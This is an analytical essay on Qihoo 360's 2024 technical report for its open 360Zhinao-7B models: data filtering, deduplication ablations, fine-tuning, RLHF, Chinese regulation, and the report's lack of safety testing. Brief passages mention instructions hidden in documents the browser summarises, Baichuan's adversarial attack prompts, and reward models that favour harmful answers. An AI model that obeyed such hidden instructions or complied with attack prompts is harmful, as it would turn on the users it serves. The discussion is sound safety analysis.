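# The 360Zhinao Technical Report (Qihoo 360, May 2024)

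## Qihoo 360, China's first generative AI rules and the release of the models

The *360Zhinao Technical Report* (2024) describes how the Chinese internet security company Qihoo 360 built 360Zhinao-7B, a family of language models that anyone can download and run. It details which web pages the team filtered out and by what rules, how much duplicate text the team removed, and how it chose the examples that taught the model to chat. The report contains almost nothing about the models' safety. It has no safety section and no test of whether the chat models refuse dangerous requests, and the only limitation the team states outright is that the work covers models of 7 billion parameters and no larger ones. This omission matters for AI safety because Qihoo 360 specializes in security and the Chinese government requires a safety assessment before a chatbot opens to the public. The company still released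 the 7B models in a form it cannot recall, with no published account of how safely they behave.

### The company

Qihoo 360, also known as 360 Security Technology, is based in Beijing and listed in Shanghai. It is best known for antivirus software, according to Asia Business Outlook. It also makes a web browser and runs a search engine. Huanqiu's *《人工智能大模型体验报告2.0》发布*, an undated and rather promotional news item, describes the search engine as China's second largest. "Zhinao" means "smart brain", and English-language coverage often calls the company's AI product 360 Smart Brain.

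360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, has been the public face of this work and has often talked about safety. Sina reported that at a computer security conference in October 2023 he called large models a "double-edged sword" that would bring unprecedented security challenges, and said the biggest obstacle ahead was making a model that was truly safe and usable. Huanqiu lists four principles that 360 had adopted for its enterprise models: safe, benevolent, trustworthy and controllable. The company therefore had a public position on model safety about half a year before it released the 7B models, so the report's omission of the subject probably doesn't mean that nobody at 360 had thought about it.

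### How a developer makes a chat model

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The numbers inside the function are its parameters, or weights. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, sets their values: the developer feeds in an enormous text collection and keeps nudging the weights so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. Written out, training pushes down the sum

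$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Nothing in the formula separates a helpful continuation from a harmful one. The model picks up whatever regularities the text contains, which is why the choice of text matters so much.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. In the sample code from Qihoo 360 (2024), the input for the base model is a numbered list of the first five of the twenty-four solar terms in the Chinese calendar, and the sensible continuation is the sixth. The input for the chat model is a request to introduce the singer and actor Andy Lau, followed by a question about "his" best-known works, which makes sense only if the model treats the two messages as one conversation.

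Getting from the first kind of behaviour to the second takes further training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model on example prompts paired with good answers. Many developers then collect human judgements about which of two answers is better and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to score new answers. They adjust the chat model until its answers score highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The 360 team calls all of this further training "alignment". People in AI safety usually use that word for the more demanding goal of getting a system to do what its designers or users intend without causing harm. In the 360 report it refers to a stage of training, so a chapter with that heading need not contain any safety work.

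A technical report is a developer's own paper on how it built a model and how the model scored. Usually no journal has reviewed it and no rule sets its contents, so the developer picks the benchmarks and decides what to leave out. The 360 team complains that "some crucial intermediate information on model production is absent in existing literature" and offers its own account as a step towards openness, so it seems fair to hold the report to that standard.

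### The Interim Measures

When 360 released these models, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services had been in force since 15 August 2023. Seven government bodies issued them, led by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator had published a draft only that April.

Under Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the Measures apply to the use of generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. The article excludes companies, universities, research institutes and others that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to that public. In *平衡与发展*, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, single out this exclusion as a change from the draft. In their view, it greatly lightened the compliance burden at the development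 stage and reassured firms that wanted to use generative AI only for their own staff.

Two later articles contain the most relevant duties. Article 7 covers training data for both pretraining and later tuning. A provider must use data and foundation models from lawful sources, must not infringe intellectual property, and needs consent or another legal basis for using personal information. It must also take effective steps to improve the quality of the data, meaning its truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity.

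Article 17 covers services "with public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation". Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithm with the authorities, under China's existing rules for recommendation algorithms. Two other Han Kun lawyers, 解 and 赵 (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, describe these two procedures as the core regulatory requirement for generative AI products. In practice, these procedures worked as permission to launch. Qian (2023), in *China’s IFlytek, 360 Release AI-Powered LLMs to Public*, wrote that businesses had to submit security assessments and get clearance before they could release AI products to the public. In February 2024, a technical document, TC260-003, set out what such an assessment has to show.

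None of these articles mentions downloadable weights. The Measures define a provider as someone who offers a generative AI service, expressly including access through a programming interface, where the model stays on the provider's machines and customers send it text. This differs from putting a file on GitHub. The natural reading is that publishing weights counts as development, which Article 2 exempts, and that the duties begin with whoever uses the model to run a chatbot open to the mainland public. This is an inference from the text, not a ruling by the regulator.

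The difference matters for safety because the operator of a hosted service can screen prompts and answers, cut off abusive users, or shut the service down. Authorities and app stores can also intervene. 解 and 赵 report that on 31 July 2023 a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services, telling the developers that they lacked the permits China required. With open weights, the only safeguards included in the file are those the developer trained into the model, and users can train it further, using scripts that 360 supplies. The rules are therefore lightest at the point where the developer gives up control. The practical stakes are modest for a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, but the same reading of Article 2 would apply to a much stronger one.

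### From the Zhinao service to the open models

Zhinao began as a hosted product. Zhou demonstrated it publicly on 26 April 2023. According to the World Internet Conference's *360 Group* (2023), it ran at the time on a model called 360GPT, was already built into 360's search engine and was open for testing. Individuals could later apply for a closed beta on the company's website. Li, reporting for the Chinese news site Jiemian, quotes Zhou at that point taking back his earlier estimate that ChatGPT was two years ahead of Chinese models.

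On 31 August 2023, a first group of eight developers passed the procedure under the Interim Measures. In a research note published by Yicai Global as *Zheshang Securities* (2023), a Chinese broker expected Zhinao to open as well.

Sources disagree about the day Zhinao opened. Qian, in an article dated 6 September, writes that people had received full access the day before, and Asia Business Outlook also gives 5 September. But TMTPost's *Another 14 AI Large Models in Third Batch Registered With Regulator* (2024) reports that the company announced on 20 September that Zhinao was open from that day. Qian's article was published two weeks before then, so the earlier date must be right for the first opening. TMTPost was writing four months after the event and may have reported a second announcement.

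This hosted service and the open models have little documented in common beyond their name. Gelonghui (2024) reported that on 31 January 2024 the company described Zhinao 4.0 as a self-developed model with 100 billion parameters, roughly fourteen times as many as the open models have. In the same statement, the company said Zhinao was among the first four models to pass an official Chinese conformity assessment, in December 2023. That result applies to the large hosted model, not to the 7B models.

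Qihoo 360 released the open models in April 2024. Its GitHub page gives the release date as 11 April in one place and 12 April in another, and the history of *360Zhinao-7B-Chat-32K-Int4*, one of the downloadable versions, shows a licence file uploaded on 11 April. It is less certain when the report first appeared. The 12 April entry on GitHub links to the report, but it also links to the copy on the preprint server arXiv, which dates from May, so somebody edited the entry later. The arXiv version also cites a preprint from mid-April, so if a version of the report was released with the weights, the team revised it before posting it to arXiv.

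No source shows that the 2023 clearance covered the 7B models. TMTPost's history of the approvals mentions Zhinao and a separate 360 model called Qiyuan, which the authorities approved in November 2023, but it does not mention a 7B version of either. This omission is weak evidence that the 7B models were not cleared, because a single approved product could include small models. Another product in the same article comes in three sizes, with 33, 13 and 7 billion parameters. If publishing weights falls outside the Measures, 360 also had no need to file the 7B models at all.

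However, the 360Zhinao Technical Report states that the 32K and 360K models run in the backend of 360's AI browser. The 360K model works offline, processing long documents in advance. The 32K model works online, producing summaries, mind maps and answers while users wait. A browser feature that generates text for the mainland public appears to be the kind of service that Article 2 covers. So the exemption for development may apply to the GitHub upload, while the same models, or closely related ones, are still subject to the Measures when used in a 360 product. The report does not mention any assessment or filing for the browser.

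### What 360 released, and on what terms

The April release consisted of one base model and three chat models, which differ in context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The three chat models handle about 4,000, 32,000 and 360,000 tokens. Qihoo 360 said the longest context holds around 500,000 Chinese characters and was the longest of any open Chinese model on the day of release. All four models started from the same pretraining run on 3.4 trillion tokens. The download page for *360Zhinao-7B-Base* lists about 15.5 gigabytes of weights, which fit on a single high-end graphics card. Qihoo 360 also released compressed versions of the three chat models that need even less memory. In May it added two smaller models for search tasks and a version of Meta's Llama 3 with its context extended to 360,000 tokens.

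Qihoo 360 releases the source code under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software without asking, but it releases the weights under its own 360 Zhinao Open-Source Model License. On the model card, the company writes that the models "support commercial use" but tells anyone who wants to use them commercially, or train them further for commercial purposes, to apply by e-mail. Anyone sorting models by licence on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, would miss these terms because the whole package, including the weights, is labelled Apache 2.0 there.

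The e-mail application is the only condition on use that the company states on the card. For everything else it refers readers to the licence file, so the card alone does not show whether 360 forbids particular uses, such as generating illegal content or writing malicious code. Qihoo 360's *360 SmartBrain Open Platform User Service Agreement* (2024) does not settle this either, because it is a contract with people who use 360's own servers, and someone running the weights at home has not signed it. Even a strict clause in the model licence would only give the company grounds to complain after the fact. 360 does learn who its commercial users are if they apply by e-mail.

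The company later relaxed its terms. It released a second generation of the 7B model in November 2024 and a third in April 2025. Qihoo 360's *360Zhinao3* (2025) describes the third as free for commercial use. In June 2026, the card for the original base model still carried the e-mail condition, and Qihoo 360's *360Zhinao-7B-Base* page on Hugging Face showed 18 downloads for the previous month.

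## How the training data were filtered, deduplicated and mixed

Web pages make up nearly two thirds of 360Zhinao-7B's training text, and most of the data work described in the *360Zhinao Technical Report* went into reducing them. The team selected pages, cleaned them, removed duplicates and mixed the rest with books, code and other material. Only a few of the filters concern safety.

### Choosing the pages

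The first filters apply to whole websites. The team discards every page from a blacklist of pornographic, violent and "cheating" sites and dead links. It gives priority to a whitelist of sites that staff have reviewed by hand. It rates sites on neither list by their registration status, authority and past performance, and keeps pages from the highly rated ones. 360 operates a search engine, so it probably had much of this information already.

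The team then filters the pages further with a "sensitive keyword library", but doesn't say how many keywords it contains, give any examples, or explain whether one match is enough to drop a page. "Sensitive" could cover pornography, gambling or the political terms that Chinese platforms censor, and each choice would leave a different gap in the model's knowledge.

The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), published two months earlier on a Chinese model that the 360 team uses as a comparison, does give such details. Its developers blocked about 13 million domains and 36,289 words, and trained separate classifiers to catch pornography and toxic language. *WanJuan-CC* (2024), which describes an English web dataset with block lists of the same size, explains that a carelessly chosen word list deletes too much text. Its developers therefore left out words likely to do that and relied on classifiers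 to catch what the list missed. The 360 team mentions no toxicity classifier.

Word lists can also remove text about some groups more often than others. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven published filters over samples of English web text. One word list removed 4.2% of the sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. Nobody outside 360 can run that check on its keyword library. Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports and found that other developers now tend not to release their filtering scripts or results either. The 360 team wrote a good deal more about filtering than the few generic lines they quote as typical from the report on Google's Gemma models.

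At the end of this stage, the team removed pages that duplicated another page's address or body text, then used FastText, a small, fast text classifier, to keep only the languages it wanted. It also dropped any English page that contained Chinese characters, which presumably removed some English writing about China. Together, the filters in this stage removed 12.66% of the data.

### Cleaning the text

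The team trained a second FastText model to label each paragraph of a web page as junk or not, where junk includes menus, copyright notices, advertisements and links to related stories. They expanded its training set to millions of examples over several rounds. They used the labels of all the paragraphs in a document to decide whether to delete each one, to avoid breaking up coherent articles.

The team puts this classifier's F1 score at 99%. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of flagged items that really are junk, with recall $R$, the share of all junk that the classifier flags:

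$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A classifier gets a high F1 only if its precision and recall are both high. But the score also depends on the test set, which the 360Zhinao Technical Report does not describe. The training was "semi-supervised", meaning that many examples had no human label. If many test examples also had none, the 99% F1 partly measures the model's agreement with itself.

Seven rules then filter whole documents. They remove pages with too much punctuation, too many paragraphs that end in an ellipsis or without any punctuation, too many abnormally long or short English words and numbers, too many short paragraphs, or too many repeated sentences and phrases. The team does not publish the thresholds but says it set them loosely for examination papers, to avoid deleting those by accident.

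The quality filter is a classifier built on BERT, an older language model better suited to sorting text than writing it. The team trained it on 60,000 samples that people had labeled, about half of them good and half bad. Good text had to be informative, coherent and free of pornography and violence. The classifier reached an F1 score of 85%.

An F1 of 85% allows many mistakes. A classifier would get that score on an evenly split test if it caught 85% of bad pages and wrongly flagged 15% of good ones. In a batch of 1,000 pages with 100 bad ones, it would catch 85 bad pages, miss 15 and throw away 135 good ones. The bigger problem for safety is that a single score covers both dullness and violence, so readers can't tell from it how many violent or pornographic pages got through.

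Last, the team uses regular expressions, which describe text patterns, to find personal information and replace it with placeholders. It lists e-mail addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers as targets, but doesn't mention names, home addresses or Chinese identity numbers. Names are hard to catch with patterns, but identity numbers have a fixed format, so it would be odd to leave them out. The team says this step is meant to protect users and does little for performance. It doesn't report how many items it replaced or missed.

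The cleaning stage removed 53.65% of the text.

### Removing duplicates

Copies of a page often differ slightly, so exact matching misses them. The team used MinHash, a method for finding near-copies. It breaks each document into short overlapping word sequences and measures how far two sets of sequences, $A$ and $B$, overlap:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Comparing billions of pages pair by pair would take far too long. MinHash instead uses a hash function to turn every sequence into an effectively random number and keeps only each document's smallest number. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability $J$. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a short signature, and the share of matching entries in two signatures estimates $J$. Locality-sensitive hashing then splits the signatures into blocks and compares only documents whose signatures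 match in at least one whole block.

The 360Zhinao report gives only one deduplication setting, a hash length of 128 bits, so another developer could not reproduce the step. The settings determine which documents count as copies. The developers of *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual web dataset, used 14 blocks of 8 hashes over five-word sequences, which match two documents with an overlap of 0.8 about 92% of the time and two with an overlap of 0.5 about 5% of the time. The InternLM2 developers used 128 hash functions, five-word sequences and a threshold of 0.7.

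Document deduplication removed 15.40%, but the team doesn't specify what each of its three percentages is a share of. If all three are shares of the original crawl, then

$$100 - 12.66 - 53.65 - 15.40 = 18.29\%$$

of it remains. If each is a share of what entered that stage, the figure is

$$0.8734 \times 0.4635 \times 0.8460 \approx 34.2\%.$$

The wording allows both readings. In either case the true yield is lower, because the team later removed repeated paragraphs and sentences. It gives no totals for those steps and doesn't break the percentages down by filter. The 12.66%, for example, combines the effects of the blacklist and the keyword library with the removal of duplicate pages and unwanted languages, so the amount of text removed for safety reasons is unknown.

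The team groups identical paragraphs and deletes 30% of each group, so a paragraph that appears on 1,000 pages remains on 700. It cuts repeated sentences much more heavily, keeping only $\sqrt{N}$ of $N$ copies. A sentence that occurs 10,000 times remains in 100 places, and one that occurs four times remains in two. To avoid damaging very short sentences, the team joins text in a sliding window of 16 units. It doesn't explain whether these units are characters, words or something else.

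### The small-scale experiments

The team tested these choices with ablations, experiments that compare models trained with and without one component. Each model had 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, half from a fixed mixture and half from the data under test.

The team scored the models in three ways. It used part of OpenCompass, a public evaluation framework that it found too unstable and insensitive for small models. It built its own benchmark, 360Eval, from public datasets for reading comprehension, classification, extraction, translation, examinations and summarization, with several wordings of each prompt. It also turned each small model into a chat model and graded the answers with its own reward model, which it calls the SFT evaluation. None of the listed categories covers toxic or dangerous output. The published ablations cover only deduplication, so they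 don't show whether the blacklist, the keyword library or the quality filter changed how the model behaves.

Document deduplication raised the loss on the training data and lowered it on held-out text. Both changes are what one would hope for, since repeated text is easy to predict and removing it helps the model on text it has not seen. The benchmark results are less convincing. The team claims gains of 1.47% on the SFT evaluation, 0.99% on 360Eval and 0.02% on OpenCompass, and concludes that its own two tests are more sensitive. But the averages in its tables rise by 0.85, 0.25 and 0.25 points, or about 1.9%, 1.3% and 0.8% in relative terms, and neither set of figures matches the claimed gains. The averages agree with the individual scores beside them, so the error is probably in the prose. In points, 360Eval and OpenCompass rose by the same amount, which doesn't support calling 360Eval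 more sensitive.

Even the OpenCompass gain may depend on only a few answers. Every score in the language category is a multiple of 1/104, as it would be if that category had only 104 questions. If so, the category's rise from 59.62 to 63.46 is four more correct answers. They add 0.77 points to the five-category average, three times the reported gain, and the average of the other four categories falls. With 104 questions, chance alone produces errors of about five points.

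Paragraph deduplication has much better support:

| Share of duplicate paragraphs deleted | SFT evaluation | 360Eval | OpenCompass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.92 | 21.00 | 32.29 |
| 10% | 48.79 | 20.27 | 34.05 |
| 20% | 49.75 | 21.70 | 32.22 |
| 30% | 53.04 | 23.17 | 34.61 |
| 40% | 51.41 | 22.51 | 33.48 |
| 50% | 52.33 | 22.45 | 33.61 |

All three measures peak at 30%, and the five-point gain on the SFT evaluation is the largest effect in the appendix. The evidence for choosing exactly 30% is weaker, because it beats 50% by only 0.71 points on the SFT evaluation, and 50% beats 40%. The team attributes the pattern to diversity leveling off at 30%, but random variation between runs could produce the same small differences.

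The experiments do not support the team's claim that they "unequivocally demonstrate" the benefit of sentence deduplication. The 360Eval score rose from 20.57 to 21.21, but the OpenCompass score fell from 33.80 to 32.94. Most of that fall comes from the same language category and amounts to three questions, so it is weak evidence of harm, just as the earlier rise was weak evidence of benefit. More seriously, the team does not explain whether the data in this experiment had already gone through paragraph deduplication. The model with 30% of duplicate paragraphs removed scored higher on all three measures than the model with sentence deduplication, so it is unclear what the harsher rule adds.

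Results elsewhere give some reason for doubt. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports trying several ways of removing repeated lines across all web snapshots, after near-duplicate documents had been removed within each one. All of them made the model worse. These methods kept only one copy of each repeated line or three-line span, which removes even more common text than the square-root rule does, so this doesn't refute the 360 result. The *FineWeb2* developers kept one copy of each document, recorded how many there had been, and used the counts to decide which documents to repeat in training. That helped even in languages where deduplication alone had made little difference.

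The 360 team reports no repeated runs or error bars for these ablations. In *Light-R1*, a later paper from the same company, Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that scores for the same model could differ by over 3 points between runs when they sampled 16 or fewer answers per question. They called such randomness "unacceptable" for comparing models. They tested mathematical reasoning, so the figure does not carry over directly, but most of the differences in the 360Zhinao ablations are smaller than 3 points.

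### The final mixture

The published mixture is 63.33% web pages, 9.25% code, 7.31% mathematics, 6.20% books, 2.85% patents, 2.38% academic papers, 0.96% encyclopedia text and 7.72% "other". If these are shares of the 3.4 trillion tokens, "other" is about 260 billion tokens. This category may include some of the legal, financial and ancient texts that the team mentions among its sources.

The team chose the data proportions by grid search, trying a range of combinations and keeping the best. It also tried DoReMi, which sets the proportions automatically, and mixing by source and by topic, but found no "statistically significant improvements". The team deserves credit for reporting a negative result, but it publishes neither the scores nor the significance test.

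The filters described above apply to the web pages. For the remaining 37% of the mixture, the team describes no safety filter and no removal of personal information, although public code often contains e-mail addresses. The team names hardly any sources apart from Wikipedia and doesn't say whether it had permission to use the books. It describes the corpus as mainly Chinese, English and code but doesn't give the proportions. The InternLM2 developers reported that English web pages made up 67.51% of their text data by size and Chinese web pages 18.95%, and they named Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, as their main source of pages.

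### Base-model scores and leaked test questions

The base model, 360Zhinao-7B, averaged 56.15 over eleven benchmarks. It ranked third among the 15 models of similar size that the team compared, behind ChatGLM3-6B (58.67) and InternLM2-7B (58.01). It came first on four tests: C-Eval (Chinese exam questions, 74.11), MMLU (English exam questions, 67.44), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation, 83.05) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage, 78.59). It was weaker at mathematics and programming. It scored 53.83 on GSM8K (school word problems), against 70.6 for InternLM2-7B, and 35.98 on the coding test HumanEval, against 53.05 for Qwen1.5-7B. This was a good result for a first open release in spring 2024, though not quite the "outstanding overall performance" that the team claims.

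Qihoo 360 trained the second-generation base model on 10 trillion tokens in the first stage alone, according to the model's 360Zhinao page. It then trained the third generation on another 700 billion tokens without changing the architecture, and credits the improvement mainly to better data.

The 360 team skipped the usual step of removing benchmark questions from the training data, to save computation "during data iterations". Such questions circulate on the web, and a model trained on them can score well by remembering the answers, so this contamination could have inflated the 2024 scores. The team cites OpenAI's GPT-3 paper for the view that a little contamination does not make comparisons unfair. It says its own experiments support this, but doesn't show them.

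This shortcut is reasonable for comparing two versions of the same small model, since much of the leaked material is in both. It is less reasonable for comparing the finished model with other companies' models, and the team does not make clear whether anyone cleaned the final corpus. The loose cleaning thresholds for exam papers add to the worry because these papers, though useful for training, are where copies of C-Eval or MMLU questions are most likely to turn up. None of this proves that the scores are inflated, and the other 14 models may have the same problem.

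Qihoo 360 did remove test data from training data in other projects. For 360Zhinao-search, one of the small search models from May 2024, it reports removing every query and passage in the test set from the training data. In 2025, Wen and colleagues checked public mathematics datasets and found 325 matches with the MATH-500 benchmark in one of them. They removed such questions from their own training data, including copies in which only the numbers had changed.

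## How the chat models were trained, and what the report omits about safety

Qihoo 360 appears to have trained its released chat models by supervised fine-tuning alone. The *360Zhinao Technical Report* also has a section on RLHF, which the team had worked on since early 2023, but the results in that section seem to come from models that 360 did not release. The team does not describe any step in either process meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests.

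### The fine-tuning data

In early 2023 the team collected as many prompt-answer pairs as possible, adding every batch its annotators finished and every open dataset it could get. The chat model improved as the collection grew. By the middle of the year the team had over 10 million pairs, too many to clean repeatedly, so it decided to keep only hundreds of thousands.

Staff grouped the prompt-answer pairs by source, rated a random sample from each source by hand, and dropped the sources that scored below a threshold. Annotators then labeled a seed set by category and difficulty. The team fine-tuned a 360Zhinao model on those labels and used it to label the rest. The team then corrected labels, removed or reweighted some of the data, deleted or changed "unreasonable" prompts, and rewrote answers. About 600,000 pairs remained when 360 released the 7B models.

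The annotation team had around 20 people, or one for every 30,000 pairs, so it seems unlikely that they examined most of the answers closely. Developers of similar models used very different amounts of data. *Yi* (2024), from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, describes using fewer than 10,000 dialogues, every one of which the company's engineers checked. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes collecting over 100,000 examples, and the *InternLM2 Technical Report* describes using 10 million, about as many as 360 had found unmanageable. The 360 team's preference for quality over quantity is plausible, but it has published no experiment comparing its large and small collections.

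English makes up less than 5% of the fine-tuning data. The team found that adding good English examples improved results even on a purely Chinese test, and suggested that learning to follow instructions in one language helps in all languages. If so, any refusals the model learned in Chinese might partly carry over to English, but the team didn't test this.

For mathematics, the team taught the model to write Python code that a separate program runs. Staff checked these examples one by one, and the team describes no such check for the rest of the fine-tuning data. The team deleted other prompts as "unreasonable" but doesn't explain what it meant by the word. If it included requests for help with crimes, deleting them would also have removed chances to teach the model to refuse.

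### Reward models and RLHF

In the usual design of a reward model, the difference between its scores for two answers, $r_A$ and $r_B$, determines the probability that a person would prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Training adjusts the reward model to assign a higher probability to the answers people chose. The 360 team collected over 1.5 million pairs of answers from open datasets, its annotators and earlier comparisons of models. It trained reward models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They picked the preferred answer in about 70% to 75% of validation pairs, and the larger models did better.

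An overall accuracy of 70% to 75% is respectable for a reward model, since guessing would get 50% and many pairs of answers are so close in quality that people disagree about them. Yang and colleagues report that their reward model was right 54.5% of the time when annotators were unsure which answer was better, and 81.5% of the time when one was much better.

We can learn little about safety from the accuracy reported for 360Zhinao's reward model, because the report doesn't give separate figures for helpfulness and harmlessness or specify whether annotators judged harmlessness at all. A reward model can do well on one and badly on the other. In the InternLM2 report's tests, UltraRM agreed with people 75.02% of the time on a helpfulness set but only 37.02% on a harmlessness set, where it tended to favor the answer that people thought more harmful. InternLM2's own reward model scored 73.19%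 on the same harmlessness set.

This gap could affect the released models even if they never went through RLHF. The 360 team also uses its reward model to compare versions of its chat models, to choose the best of several open models' answers to a prompt, and to filter training data. If the reward model gave higher scores to answers that comply with dangerous requests, these uses could make the chat models more likely to comply too.

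For the RLHF itself, the team started from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO normally needs four models: the chat model, a frozen copy that keeps it from changing too much, the reward model, and a value network that predicts future reward. The 360 team mostly uses a variant similar to a published method called ReMax, which drops the value network. ReMax generates a random answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and also the answer $\bar{y}$ that the model gives when it always picks the likeliest next token. It then makes $y$ more or less likely according to the sign and size of

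$$r(x,y) - r(x,\bar{y}).$$

This saves memory, and the team says its system can train models of up to about 100 billion parameters.

The gains were small on general tasks, where the team concedes they were less significant than OpenAI's, and larger on narrow tasks. The translation model in 360's browser translated better and mixed Chinese and English less often, and a model for using software tools made more accurate function calls. The team thinks reward models for narrow tasks are easier to train, and it could also add simple rules to detect errors such as mixed languages. It gives no scores for any of these improvements.

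The team describes the released 4K chat model as "trained with standard SFT", and for the 32K and 360K models it mentions further pretraining and fine-tuning but no RLHF. It also says at the start of the alignment chapter that it performed both SFT and RLHF on "the pretrained models", which leaves some doubt. The more specific descriptions are better evidence, and they suggest that the RLHF results are for other, internal models. InternLM2's developers avoided this confusion by releasing their chat models from both before and after RLHF.

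### Longer contexts

The chat models keep track of word order with rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which rotates pairs of numbers inside the model by an angle that depends on the token's position. For position $m$ and pair $i$, the angle is

$$m\,b^{-2i/d},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vector and $b$ is a constant called the base. A larger base slows the rotation, which helps a model trained on short texts cope with much longer ones. The team first raised the base from 10,000 to 1,000,000 for the 32K model and then to 50,000,000 for the 360K model. It later found that using 50,000,000 for both did the 32K model no harm and preserved more of the 360K model's ability on shorter texts.

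The 32K model averaged 45.18 on the Chinese tasks that the team chose from LongBench, a benchmark for long documents. It scored highest among the models under 10 billion parameters in the comparison, just ahead of ChatGLM3-6B-32k at 44.62. The 360K model averaged 39.25. Most of the drop came from code completion, where the score fell from 61.64 to 39.75. The team attributes this to the lack of code in the last stage of training and reports that adding some in later experiments fixed the problem.

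The last training stage could also have affected refusals. The report lists only long human-labeled examples and synthetic questions about documents for that stage. If none of these included a refusal, the 360K model may refuse less often than the 4K model. This is speculation, but a short test of both models would settle it.

Long contexts also create a security problem that 360 should know well. Its browser uses these models to summarize documents, and a stranger can hide instructions to the model in a document. The team tested whether the 360K model could find a fact buried in a long text, but reports no test of whether the model would follow instructions hidden in one.

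### The chat scores

The 4K chat model scored 6.20 out of 10 on MT-bench, which uses GPT-4 to judge answers to 80 two-part questions. Baichuan2-7B-Chat scored 6.01 and Qwen-7B-Chat 5.99. Qwen was slightly ahead on the first part, 6.57 to 6.51. The 360 model gained its lead on the follow-ups, where it scored 5.88 against 5.56 for Baichuan and 5.40 for Qwen. This is consistent with its training, to which the team added about 5,000 conversations designed to teach the model to handle several turns.

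The three other models in this comparison were all from 2023, although the team had compared its base model with newer ones. InternLM2's developers report an MT-bench score of 7.7 for their 7B chat model and 7.1 for the version without RLHF. The scores aren't strictly comparable with the 360 model's, because different versions of GPT-4 may have judged the answers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the 360 model was not among the best of its size by spring 2024.

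The team also tested the 4K model on 1,100 internal prompts, where it averaged 0.79, compared with 0.77 for Qwen-7B-Chat. The team doesn't explain how it scored the answers. If each answer counted as right or wrong, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.02. The categories named in the report include question answering, summarization, reasoning and code, but not safety.

### What the team leaves out

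The 360 team describes no safety measures apart from the data filters. It doesn't mention training examples in which the model refuses a request, or preference labels for harmlessness. It reports no adversarial testing, in which people try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, and no tests for toxicity, bias or political content. It doesn't discuss how people might misuse the open weights, and it gives no advice to companies that want to build a public service on them.

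Qihoo 360's GitHub page also has no safety results or advice for deployers, and the system prompt in its sample requests is "You are a helpful assistant." With its default settings, the fine-tuning script on the same page needs only one machine with eight GPUs, so a small company could change the model's behavior considerably.

360 may still have done safety work that the report omits. Its annotators may have written refusals, and some of the open datasets and the answers it collected from other chat models may have included them. Safety work can easily go unreported. Yi's developers, for example, built their own test of helpfulness and harmlessness but published only outside results because their internal test might be unfair to other models. Anyone can download the 360 models and test their behavior, but that wouldn't reveal what instructions 360 gave its annotators, which only the company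 can disclose.

The team also leaves out basic facts about the training run. It doesn't report the type or number of chips, the training time, the total compute, the batch size or the peak learning rate. It does say that the learning rate fell to 10% of its peak, which is not much help without the peak. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token, so the pretraining run needed roughly

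$$6 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times (3.4 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. Yang and colleagues trained on 1,024 Nvidia A800 chips at over 180 trillion operations per second, presumably per chip. At that speed the 360 run would have taken about nine days. They also give a peak learning rate of 0.0002 for their 7B model, while InternLM2's developers report 0.0003 and batches of 4 million tokens. These gaps make the 360 work harder to reproduce but matter much less for safety.

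### What other Chinese developers reported

Baichuan, another Chinese developer, had published far more about safety eight months earlier. Yang and colleagues report that ten experts with experience in internet security, 360's own specialty, wrote the first safety prompts. The experts then guided 50 outside annotators in attacking an early version of the model, and this work produced 200,000 attack prompts. The team used this material in fine-tuning and later ran PPO with a reward model that covered both helpfulness and harmlessness. They found that harmlessness improved a lot after safety training, while helpfulness stayed largely the same.

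The Baichuan 2 report also gives safety scores. On Toxigen, a test of hateful text about minority groups, Baichuan 2's 7B base model scored 11.72 and Meta's LLaMA 2-7B scored 12.28 (lower is better). On the Baichuan team's own test for chat models, which has 70,000 prompts in seven categories, Baichuan 2-7B-Chat averaged 95.45% and LLaMA 2-7B-Chat averaged 90.83%.

The chat scores call for some caution because Baichuan wrote the test. Most of its 7B model's lead over LLaMA 2-7B-Chat comes from "sensitive topics", where it scored 78.20% and the LLaMA model scored 51.90%. In a Chinese test this category probably includes politics, where an answer may count as safe because it avoids the subject. Across the other six categories the two models average about 98% and 97%, and Vicuna 13B does slightly better than both. Even so, readers can see what Baichuan tested and dispute it.

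The safety section in *Yi* is much less detailed. 01.AI's developers list the risks they covered, including self-harm, hate speech and cybersecurity threats, and say they added matching examples to the fine-tuning data. They also trained on simulated attacks, which they say "effectively improved the model's resilience against malicious use", but they give no figures to support this.

InternLM2's developers screened their fine-tuning data for harmlessness and also trained their reward model on harmlessness. But their 73.19% score is for the reward model, and they report no safety test of the chat models themselves.

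| Models | Safety in chat training | Attack prompts | Safety score for a chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan 2 | Fine-tuning and RLHF | 200,000 | 95.45% on its own test (7B) |
| Yi | Fine-tuning | Yes, number not given | None |
| InternLM2 | Screened data and reward model | Not mentioned | None |
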